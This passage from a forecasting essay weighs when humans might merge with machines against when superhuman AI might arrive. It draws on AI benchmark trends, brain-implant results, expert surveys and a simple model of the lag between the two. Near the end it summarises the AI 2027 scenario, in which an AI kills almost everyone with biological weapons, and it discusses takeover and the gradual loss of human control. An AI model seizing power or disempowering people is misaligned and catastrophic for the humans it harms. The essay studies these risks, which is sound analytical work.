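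A sign of merger should show that people and machines have become harder to separate. Clark and Chalmers suggest a test when they say that if we remove the external part of a coupled system, its competence will drop, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". The Codex outage was an accidental and very informal version of this test. A proper test would measure how much worse people did without the machine, and would have to allow for skills they could quickly relearn.

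### Chatbot friends and uploaded minds

Altman has suggested that people could merge with machines by becoming close friends with a chatbot. Truthdig objects that people already have intimate relationships with AI, and that this does not mean they have merged with it.

Clark and Chalmers are slightly more open to the idea. They think that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's mind could hold some of the other's beliefs. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name, and his wife Nell, who rarely forgot one and supplied them for him. But such a case depends on trust, reliance and access, and two people can be close friends without much of any of these. A chatbot that only kept its user company would therefore not extend her mind, while one that kept a record of everyone she had met might, even if she disliked it.

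Torres's more serious complaint is that the mild examples distract from a radical goal. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that uploading people's brains was "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge, and added, "I'd love that." He later signed up with the startup Nectome to have his brain digitized after his death. Torres argues that uploaded people would be so different from biological humans that they would form a new species, and that the rich owners of the technology would never let most people join them.

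Altman's "one team" doesn't have to mean uploading, though Truthdig claims it must, because a superintelligence can't become a biological human and so humans would have to become digital. The members of a team can care about one another without being made of the same material, and electrodes, which Altman also counts as a form of merging, would leave the biological brain in place. He doesn't mention uploading in his remark about people who "uplevel" either. He has, however, said that he would welcome uploading for himself.

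Torres is right that using "merge" so broadly can mislead. If the merge began with phones, uploading can sound like more of something everyone has already accepted. But phone owners can leave their phones at home, and they have not agreed to anything irreversible.

### Why a gradual process can still have a date

A gradual process can include an event with a date if the event is defined by a specific threshold. A growing child may well become taller than her mother on a particular day, but there is no day on which she becomes tall, because "tall" doesn't specify a height. Kurzweil also regards phones as an early stage of merging, and he still gives a year for the merger.

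The same is true of Altman's smooth curve. If some measure of merging starts at x₀ and doubles every d years, it reaches a chosen level L after

t = d · log₂(L / x₀)

years. No point on the curve stands out, but the curve crosses each higher level exactly once. If two forecasters choose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, their dates will differ by about 3.3 doubling times. That is a little over three years if the measure doubles every year, and 33 years if it doubles every decade. So an imprecise threshold gives a range of dates, which is wider when the process is slower.

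Altman seems to accept this in practice. In 2017 he wrote that the merge was "probably going to happen sooner than most people think", which makes sense only if people can be wrong about when it will happen. He also uses the smooth curve to describe progress toward superintelligence, yet he says that humanity is "close to building" it. If it were pointless to date the merge because it is gradual, it would also be pointless to say how close superintelligence is.

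Because merging is gradual, the question "In what year will humans and machines merge?" has no answer until someone names a threshold. Kurzweil's criterion, that the machine part of a person's intelligence should predominate, is a start. But he measures the parts by computing capacity, so someone who rented a large computer and hardly used it would count as merged. It would be better to measure how much of a person's intellectual work depends on the machine.

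A forecaster could do this by comparing the pair with each member alone. In the bird-identification experiment described earlier, people and the AI together scored 9 percentage points higher than people alone and 17 points higher than the AI alone, so each contributed something. In the trial of physicians with GPT-4, physicians using the model scored only 2 points higher than physicians without it, and 16 points lower than the model alone. Those physicians had access to a powerful machine but had hardly combined with it.

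A checkable forecast might therefore say that, by 2045, at least one in ten adults in some country will have a machine that is available all day, that they routinely rely on without checking each result, and without which they would each score less than half as well on a broad test of intellectual work. Someone who thinks merger requires a brain-computer interface could add that condition. The forecaster would also have to decide whether the person and machine together must outperform the machine alone. If so, merger will be very hard to achieve once superhuman machines exist, and it will probably come before them or not at all. Without that requirement, merger could come decades after them, but the forecaster will need another way to distinguish people who have merged with a machine from people who simply follow its instructions.

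## What measurements and expert surveys say about each date

Researchers measure progress toward superhuman AI by the tasks that models complete, and progress toward a merger mostly by how many neurons or electrodes a brain interface records from and how fast its user can communicate. On the best-known measure, AI ability doubles in months, while the number of recorded neurons has taken years to double. But nobody has shown how long a task a superhuman machine should be able to complete, or how many neurons a merger would need.

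### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to the models. It fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50 percent.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon therefore grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is about seven and a half doublings, or one every four to five months. METR estimates that the horizon has recently doubled about every four months.

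The latest values are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR (2026) had warned in January that few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models. It responded in November with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

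According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, which may explain why judgment lags behind coding.

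One independent check suggests the rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. At four months per doubling, an error of that size would shift a forecast by less than five months.

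*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different problem. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 was within this easier range, but the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours was above it and is harder to dismiss.

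A working year is about 2,000 hours, some 170 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, or a little over seven doublings. If the trend continued at four months per doubling, a model would reach that horizon in about August 2028. But it would still fail half the time at tasks that long, and METR scores it against people who can do the tasks. Superhuman machine intelligence is supposed to far surpass the best people, so even a year-long horizon would not show that it had arrived.

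### Is AI progress speeding up?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which lets it compare models that took different tests. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Epoch, it has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI has its own version of the index, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

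The index agrees fairly well with the time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent success. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months if the index rises 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months if it rises 16.4 points. The two measures aren't fully independent, since both measure performance on well-defined tests.

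The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If they are right about their own work, most of that gain does not carry over to the finished model.

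Outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help competitors. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This may not contradict METR's finding about compute, since a company can also spend on researchers and experiments.

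Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, responded that an intelligence explosion now seems likely in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him among several alarmed researchers, but reports that most people in this community expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. A doubled rate of progress is not yet an explosion in Good's sense, and a single year of data can hardly show whether one has begun.

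### AI at ordinary research work

AI does much worse on the work its developers give it than on benchmarks. Naam estimates from company data that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's figure at the same success rate was already about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Task lengths extrapolated from the capabilities index are 33 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI and 41 times the estimate for Google.

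If real work improved as quickly as benchmark scores, a 33-fold gap would be a modest delay of about 20 months, or about five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly than that rate between June and October 2026, which would mean the gap is widening.

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

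The trend in these figures is hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. As a model improves, they may give it harder work, which would hide part of the improvement. They may also learn not to give it tasks it does badly, which would exaggerate the improvement.

Epoch tested the newest models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard is far below superhuman machine intelligence, so it is hard to believe such machines already exist, but the results don't rule out their arrival within a few years.

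### What brain implants can do

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls movement. When the user tries to move a hand, software turns the activity of nearby neurons into cursor movements. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which collects the company's announcements, 21 people had the implant in January 2026. In the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, some threads pulled back out of the brain. The company says that after it made changes, 18 of the next 20 participants had better signals.

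In July 2026 Neuralink released a video of a participant driving an electric wheelchair. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) treats the video as evidence that the technology works, but notes that the company still has to show in clinical trials that it is safe, stable and effective. No health authority has approved Neuralink's implant for general use.

Surgeons pass Synchron's device, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, through a vein in the neck until it lies beside the motor cortex. This avoids opening the skull, but the electrodes pick up the combined activity of many neurons through the wall of a blood vessel. Ten people received the device in Synchron's first two trials and used it for simple tasks such as choosing items on a screen. Paradromics, whose implant has 421 electrodes, received permission from the US Food and Drug Administration in late 2025 to begin a long-term trial in people who have lost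 their speech.

University teams have produced the fastest communication. Their participants try to speak, and a program uses activity in the motor cortex to estimate which speech sounds they intend. A language model then works out the most likely words. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) reported 62 words per minute at Stanford. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger et al., 2023) reported 78 words per minute at the University of California, San Francisco. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) reported a slower system at the University of California, Davis, that made far fewer mistakes.

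| Device or team | Electrodes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Synchron | 16 | Simple choices on a screen |
| Willett and colleagues | 128 | 62 words per minute, about one word in four wrong |
| Metzger and colleagues | 253 | 78 words per minute, about one word in four wrong |
| Card and colleagues | 256 | About 32 words per minute, more than 97 percent of words correct |
| Neuralink | 1,024 | Over 10 bits per second with a cursor, up to 40 words per minute by imagined finger movements |

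People speak at about 160 words per minute, so even the fastest of these implants restores only half of its user's lost speaking speed. Neuralink's implant does better at cursor control. An able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second on Neuralink's test, and one participant with the implant passed 10 in his first week. That is remarkable for someone who can't move his hands, but it gives him roughly the same control of a computer that able-bodied people already have.

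These devices restore lost functions and do not raise intelligence. The cochlear implant, the most widely used neural implant, has restored some hearing to more than a million people. The language model in a speech implant does some arguably cognitive work, but it only predicts which words the user is already trying to say.

Two newer companies hope to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. Merge Labs, which Altman helped start, announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026. It plans to use ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain, together with molecules that make neurons easier to detect or influence. Subsense, which has raised $27 million and added Kurzweil as an adviser in September 2026, is developing nanoparticles that would enter through the nose. Its work is still preclinical, so there are no results in people to compare with the table.

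### The number of neurons that researchers can record

In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording counted the neurons recorded simultaneously in each of 56 studies from five decades. The number doubled about every seven years. Computing power has also grown exponentially, but far faster.

Urai and colleagues (2022) updated the count in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*. By then the doubling time was roughly five years for electrodes and under two years for optical imaging, which uses a microscope to record neurons that light up when active. Imaging has captured around a million neurons at once in a mouse, but it usually depends on genetically altered neurons and a window in the skull. When it covers that many cells, the microscope takes only a few pictures per second, while neurons can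 fire hundreds of times per second.

Progress in people looks more like the slow trend. In 2004 the first participant in the BrainGate trials received an implant with 96 electrodes, and in 2024 Arbaugh received one with 1,024. That is 3.4 doublings in twenty years, or one about every six years. (Electrodes are only a rough guide to neurons, because one electrode may pick up several neurons or none.)

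If an implant can now record a thousand neurons, reaching a million would take about ten doublings, which multiply the number by 1,024. That would take 70 years at seven years per doubling, or 20 years at two. The table extends this calculation to the cerebral cortex, which has about 16 billion neurons, and to the whole brain, which has about 86 billion.

| Neurons recorded | Doublings from 1,000 | Year, at 7 years each | Year, at 2 years each |
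|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 2096 | 2046 |
| 16 billion (cortex) | 24 | 2194 | 2074 |
| 86 billion (whole brain) | 26 | 2211 | 2079 |

With the faster rate, the first row almost matches Kurzweil's 2045. But meeting that date would require devices that healthy people would accept to improve as fast as microscopes used in mice have. Kurzweil expects nanorobots to make this possible. If they do, the history of electrodes would be a poor guide, because nanorobots are a different technology. Nobody has built a nanorobot that does this job in the brain, so there is no trend to project.

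Recording even a million neurons would not merge a person with a machine, because recording only carries signals out of the brain. For a machine to do part of a person's thinking, it would also have to send results back in a form her neurons could use, and engineers would have to know what the signals meant in her particular brain. Biologists have recorded most of the neurons in a live larval zebrafish, about 100,000 of them. They learned a great deal about the fish, but no machine did any of its thinking.

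It is unclear how many connections between brain and machine a merger would require. A prosthesis for working memory might need only a few thousand well-chosen connections, while new layers of neocortex might need hundreds of millions. Forecasters can't use the trend in neural recording to date a merger until they know the number required, which could move the date by decades.

### Ten bits per second

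How fast people can communicate may limit brain-computer interfaces more than the number of electrodes does. In *The unbearable slowness of being* (2025), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behavior carries about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities.

One of their examples is a typist who types 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second at five characters per word. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so she produces about 10 bits per second. Another example is solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 4 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, which comes to about 12 bits per second.

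Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cells of one eye take in over a billion bits per second, far more than a person's behavior conveys. They regard this gap as an unsolved problem, and they conclude that Musk's plan to communicate faster through an implant would meet the same limit as other behavior.

The figures for existing implants fit this view. By the same method, 78 words per minute carries about 6.5 bits per second and ordinary speech about 13. Neuralink's best cursor users reach about 10, a figure that doesn't depend on the predictability of English because all the targets in the cursor test are equally likely. The best implants are therefore already near the maximum rate at which people seem able to express themselves, and ten times as many electrodes might make an implant more accurate without letting its user communicate ten times as fast.

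In a test on sheep, Paradromics played sequences of tones, decoded them from the animals' auditory cortex, and reported more than 200 bits per second. This shows that an implant can carry far more than 10 bits per second, but the information came from a loudspeaker, not from decisions the sheep made.

In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that the estimate leaves out the control of the body. A person who trips must adjust dozens of muscles within a fraction of a second, mostly without thinking about it. Counting this behavior would make the estimate much higher. The objection seems right about the brain as a whole, and it matters for implants that control a robotic arm or a paralyzed limb. It helps Musk less, because he wants to convey ideas to an AI, and the signals that keep someone upright do not express ideas.

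Zheng and Meister's estimate has a different weakness when applied to merger. It measures the output of a whole brain, from which we can infer little about the signals between its parts. If Kurzweil's artificial layers of neocortex worked as he hopes, they would exchange signals with the biological layers before the person reached a conclusion, much as two regions of the cortex do now. Those signals could require millions of bits per second even if the person still spoke at 13 bits per second. The 10-bit limit is therefore a strong objection to merging for the sake of faster output, but only a weak objection to merger itself.

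### When forecasters expect human-level AI

Surveys about AI give dates that differ by almost a century, largely because they define the event differently.

Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to questions with fixed criteria, has two questions on general AI. The first, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, answer questions that require common sense, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, and learn an old video game. In July 2026, the median forecast from roughly 1,800 people was August 2028. The second question requires a longer and harder Turing test and adds a physical task, assembling a model car from its instructions. The median forecast from about 1,900 people was October 2032.

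The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, in April and May 2026. The survey set a much higher bar, requiring AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. The median arrival year, assuming such AI arrives by then, was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

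That assumption matters because if there is an 80 percent chance of arrival before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40 percent. The experts must therefore think that such AI becomes more likely than not sometime after 2050. But the institute has said that, judging by recent benchmarks, its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating AI progress.

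The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the definition does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks.

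The answers also change quickly. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164, so within a year the first date became 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. The researchers answered before the first reasoning models came out, so these dates are not a reliable guide to what specialists think now. They are more useful as evidence of how unstable such forecasts are.

None of these surveys dates superhuman machine intelligence directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition comes closest, but a machine could be better than nine out of ten lawyers without far surpassing the best one.

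### When neuroscientists expect brain emulation

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* Most agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in which neurons connect and how strongly. They disagreed about how much detail a copy would need to preserve. The median respondent gave about a 40 percent chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough for a successful emulation.

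The neuroscientists disagreed widely about when whole brain emulation would be possible. Their median answers were about 2045 for a roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The roundworm, *C. elegans*, has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. The median date for emulating it is about the same as Kurzweil's date for the merger of humans with AI.

The worm is an example of why a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. Its map shows which neurons connect, but little about how strongly each one affects the others or how those effects change with experience. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli et al., 2025) therefore treats emulation as three problems: recording the brain's activity, mapping its wiring and building a model that runs.

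Mapping has made the clearest progress. In 2024 a large collaboration completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons. The 1986 diagram had 302, so the number of neurons mapped has doubled nearly nine times in 38 years, or once every 4.3 years. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. At the same rate, mapping it would take another 19 doublings, until about 2107.

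Two points make a very weak trend, and mapping could speed up greatly as software takes over tracing neurons. Still, the result is within twenty years of the neuroscientists' median, and researchers would need more time to turn a map into a working emulation. The neuroscientists' date looks like a reasonable extrapolation of past progress, but it may be much too late if superhuman AI takes over the research.

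### The dates together

| Event | Who was asked | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2028 |
| General AI, including a physical task | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2032 |
| AI better than 90th-percentile professionals | Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI better than 90th-percentile professionals | Experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
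| AI better and cheaper at every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| Emulation of a roundworm | Neuroscientists, 2025 | About 2045 |
| Emulation of a mouse | Neuroscientists, 2025 | About 2065 |
| Emulation of a human | Neuroscientists, 2025 | About 2125 |

Only a few of these rows are directly comparable. The experts and superforecasters estimated when the same event would happen under the same condition, and the neuroscientists used the same concept of emulation for three animals. The two Metaculus rows differ mainly in how hard the tests are. A system could pass every Metaculus test and still be a worse lawyer than most lawyers, so the gap between 2032 and 2050 does not show a disagreement about the speed of AI. The 2023 rows give the opinions of people who had seen much weaker models.

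Subtracting one group's date from another's doesn't give a reliable estimate of the lag between superhuman AI and the merging of humans with machines. The neuroscientists' date of 2125 is 75 years after the experts' 2050 and 93 years after Metaculus's 2032, but both earlier dates are for something short of superhuman AI, and 2125 is for only one form of integration, human emulation. Emulation could also be much harder than the kind of brain-computer interface Kurzweil has in mind, so the lag before that kind of merger could be considerably shorter.

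None of these surveys asked when machine processes would do much of a living person's thinking. Most of the dates for that event come from individuals, and the best-known forecasters have a stake in the answer. Kurzweil advises Subsense, and Musk, who expects "futuristic cyborgs" between 2034 and 2039, owns much of Neuralink. Their forecasts may still be right, but there is no panel of independent specialists to compare them with, as there is for the AI dates.

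## Whether superhuman AI would hasten merger or prevent it

The surveys asked about AI and brain emulation separately. But superhuman AI would surpass people at neuroscience and designing implants. If it took over that work, the neuroscientists' date of 2125 for human emulation could be much too late. Superhuman AI could also leave people unable to merge with machines, or with no reason to.

### A century of neuroscience in a decade

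In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guesses that superhuman AI would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, and he expects neuroscience to speed up just as much. The AI he imagines is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. It would do everything biologists do, including designing experiments and directing the robots or people who carry them out.

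Amodei bases his argument on how biology has advanced. He thinks the field produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all its progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that a large supply of talented researchers could find such tools at least ten times as fast, especially since many discoveries don't depend on one another.

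He expects AI to improve fine-grained methods of measuring and changing neurons' activity, including neural probes, which he used to build. A merger would need some of these methods. He also thinks studying AI will help explain the brain, because experiments on artificial networks are much easier than experiments on living ones.

Even so, Amodei doesn't forecast a merger. In neuroscience, he mostly predicts cures for mental illness, along with some improvement in ordinary thinking. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably won't happen within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

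Forecasters on Metaculus are at least as doubtful. In November 2025, the forecast from 76 people gave a 1 percent chance that human mind uploading would happen within five years of the arrival of general AI (will_aldred, 2024, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*). The forecast on a similar question, about widely available treatments for radical life extension, was 65 percent. These forecasters apparently expect AI to transform medicine long before anyone can copy a human mind. The kind of interface Kurzweil predicts may be easier to achieve than uploading, so it could come sooner.

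MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also predict a century of progress in a decade, but they start from the supply of research effort. They estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. Their model allows for diminishing returns, both because discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out and because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. Even so, a 600-fold increase in total research effort over ten years would be enough for a century of progress. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort.

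Their forecast, however, is an average over all technology. They say it could come true even if medicine made no progress, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced fast enough. They expect a smaller acceleration wherever experiments are slow, and they mention brain-computer interfaces only in passing. The world could therefore make the century of progress they forecast while brain implants improved only modestly.

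### Experiments on living brains

Suppose half the time in a research project goes into thinking and half into waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, waiting could take up at most a tenth of the original time.

Neuroscience research involves a lot of waiting for experiments to finish. Amodei notes that animal experiments can take months, human experiments often take years, and scientists frequently need one experiment's results before they can design the next. This is why he is very skeptical that AI could make a hundred years of progress in one year.

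Brain emulation is an example of work that AI could shorten only in part. Software already traces the neurons in brain images, but according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, people must then proofread the results extensively. AI could take over the proofreading and much of the modeling. But recordings from living brains would still take as long as the behavior they capture, and scans from outside the skull are too imprecise to pick out single neurons.

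MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that when experiments are the bottleneck, it becomes worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research labor on choosing the best ones. AI could also reuse old data, run many experiments in parallel and replace some of them with simulations. This would reduce the number of experiments, but researchers would still have to develop accurate simulations of the brain.

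Amodei argues that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, since researchers need a large study to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks delays of about a year per drug would still allow radical change.

This argument is stronger for showing that an implant works than that it is safe. If an implant greatly improved people's thinking, a small trial would probably show it. But no one-year trial can show whether an electrode will still work after eight years or what it will have done to the surrounding tissue. Because the volunteers would be healthy, the risk of surgery also couldn't be justified as treatment for an illness, and regulators would not have a pandemic as a reason to hurry.

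Engineers would probably also need to try several versions of an implant. If they tried five, and observed each in people for three years before designing the next, testing would take fifteen years. AI might reduce the number of versions needed, but it couldn't speed up the three years of observation. If Vinge was right that a fast new pathway may have to be in place before birth, waiting for the first users to grow up would add about two decades.

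Laws are easier to change than biology, and Amodei suggests that AI could help create jurisdictions with less bureaucratic clinical trials. But in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, regulation remains slow. In the version where companies race ahead, superhuman AI invents new medicines every week in 2028, and they move through the US Food and Drug Administration faster than ever before but still "excruciatingly slow[ly]".

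### A simple model of the lag

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how these considerations affect the lag. Suppose that merger needs R years of research at the pace of 2026. Superhuman AI arrives in year T and multiplies the pace by k. Researchers have already done T − 2026 years of the work by then. Trials take at least m years after T, whatever the pace of research. Merger then arrives in the year

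M = T + max[(R − (T − 2026)) / k, m]

and the lag is M − T.

Setting R to 100 roughly matches the neuroscientists' median date for human emulation. If superhuman AI arrives in 2030, 96 years of research at the present pace remain. At ten times that pace, the work takes 9.6 years, so merger comes in about 2040. The table changes one input at a time from this starting case.

| Case | R | T | k | m | Merger | Lag in years |
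|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 2030 | 10 | 0 | 2040 | 10 |
| No acceleration | 100 | 2030 | 1 | 0 | 2126 | 96 |
| Half the time is waiting | 100 | 2030 | 2 | 0 | 2078 | 48 |
| Extreme acceleration | 100 | 2030 | 100 | 0 | 2031 | 1 |
| Long trials | 100 | 2030 | 10 | 15 | 2045 | 15 |
| Less research needed | 50 | 2030 | 10 | 0 | 2035 | 5 |
| More research needed | 300 | 2030 | 10 | 0 | 2060 | 30 |
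| Later AI | 100 | 2050 | 10 | 0 | 2058 | 8 |

The acceleration k has the largest effect, but mostly at low values. Raising it from 1 to 10 brings merger forward by 86 years, and raising it further to 100 adds less than nine. With fifteen years of trials, raising k above 6.4 makes no difference, because the trials then take longer than the research. For someone who expects AI to speed up neuroscience at least tenfold, the length of the trials therefore matters more than the exact acceleration.

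The case with long trials gives Kurzweil's date of 2045, and its lag is close to the sixteen years between his two dates. The match is a coincidence, because he did not use trials in his calculation.

R is the most uncertain input. An interface might need much less research than emulation, but the neuroscientists may have already assumed some help from AI when they chose 2125, in which case R should be larger than 100. BioEdge's *Mind the gap* (2025) reports that Kenneth Miller, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, thinks uploading could take centuries. The row with 300 years of research shows roughly what that would mean if AI sped up the work tenfold.

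The model also treats the acceleration as a sudden jump. AI already helps with research, and it would probably help more each year before and after T. More help before T would shorten the lag, since less work would remain when superhuman AI arrived.

### How AI could prevent a merger

The model leaves out the possibility that merger never happens. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 specialists about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants gave a median 15 percent chance that the first such systems would be brain simulations, compared with 50 percent for systems built by machine learning. Their reasons included that AI could bring brain simulation sooner and that a catastrophe could prevent it. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider such systems likely or important.

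*AI 2027* describes one such catastrophe in the ending where companies race ahead. By late 2029, people realize that they are obsolete. In mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival. In this story, the technology for capturing a human brain arrives about two years after AI surpasses every human expert, yet nobody merges with a machine, because the stored scans do no thinking and the victims never agreed to be scanned.

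A scenario's vividness isn't evidence that its ending is likely. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also regard an AI takeover as a major risk, because there is no widely accepted method for aligning very advanced systems (making their goals match human interests).

Even without violence, people could lose the power to choose. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss work by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues on how humans might gradually hand over government, culture and the economy to AI because it does each job better. Every step could be voluntary, and people could still end up with little influence. If the AI systems in charge then gave no laboratory space or funding to brain implants, people who wanted to merge might be unable to change that decision.

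A third possibility is that nobody has a practical reason to merge. The competitive pressure that Phoenix relies on would disappear if a superhuman AI gained nothing from a link to a human brain. Musk thinks people could still give the AI goals, but they could do that without surgery.

Some people would presumably want to merge for its own sake, just as many learn an instrument without hoping to earn a living from it. Others want to merge so that machines don't leave them behind or control them. If superhuman AI proved safe, this second group would have much less reason to merge, and if it proved dangerous, people might not get the chance. These possibilities seriously weaken the claim that competition will force nearly everyone to merge, but they do little to weaken the claim that some people will choose to.

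A long lag leaves more time for these dangers to occur. Suppose that in each year after superhuman AI arrives, there is a 5 percent chance that merger becomes permanently impossible. The chance that it is still possible would be about 60 percent after ten years, 46 percent after fifteen and less than 1 percent after 96. The actual risk would vary from year to year and might be highest at the start. But if there is any continuing risk, slow research both delays merger and makes it less likely.

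As with the AI surveys, a chance that the event never happens makes its overall median date later. If that chance is above half, there is no median date.

### Leaving the choice open

People who fear these outcomes can try to change them. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sets out a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also force AI labs to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe the extra decade as a time for solving alignment and for "keeping the whole thing reversible".

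If the plan worked, people could decide about merging after superhuman AI arrived, instead of having machines or a few powerful people decide for them. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, so it is better evidence that people could keep that choice than that they will.

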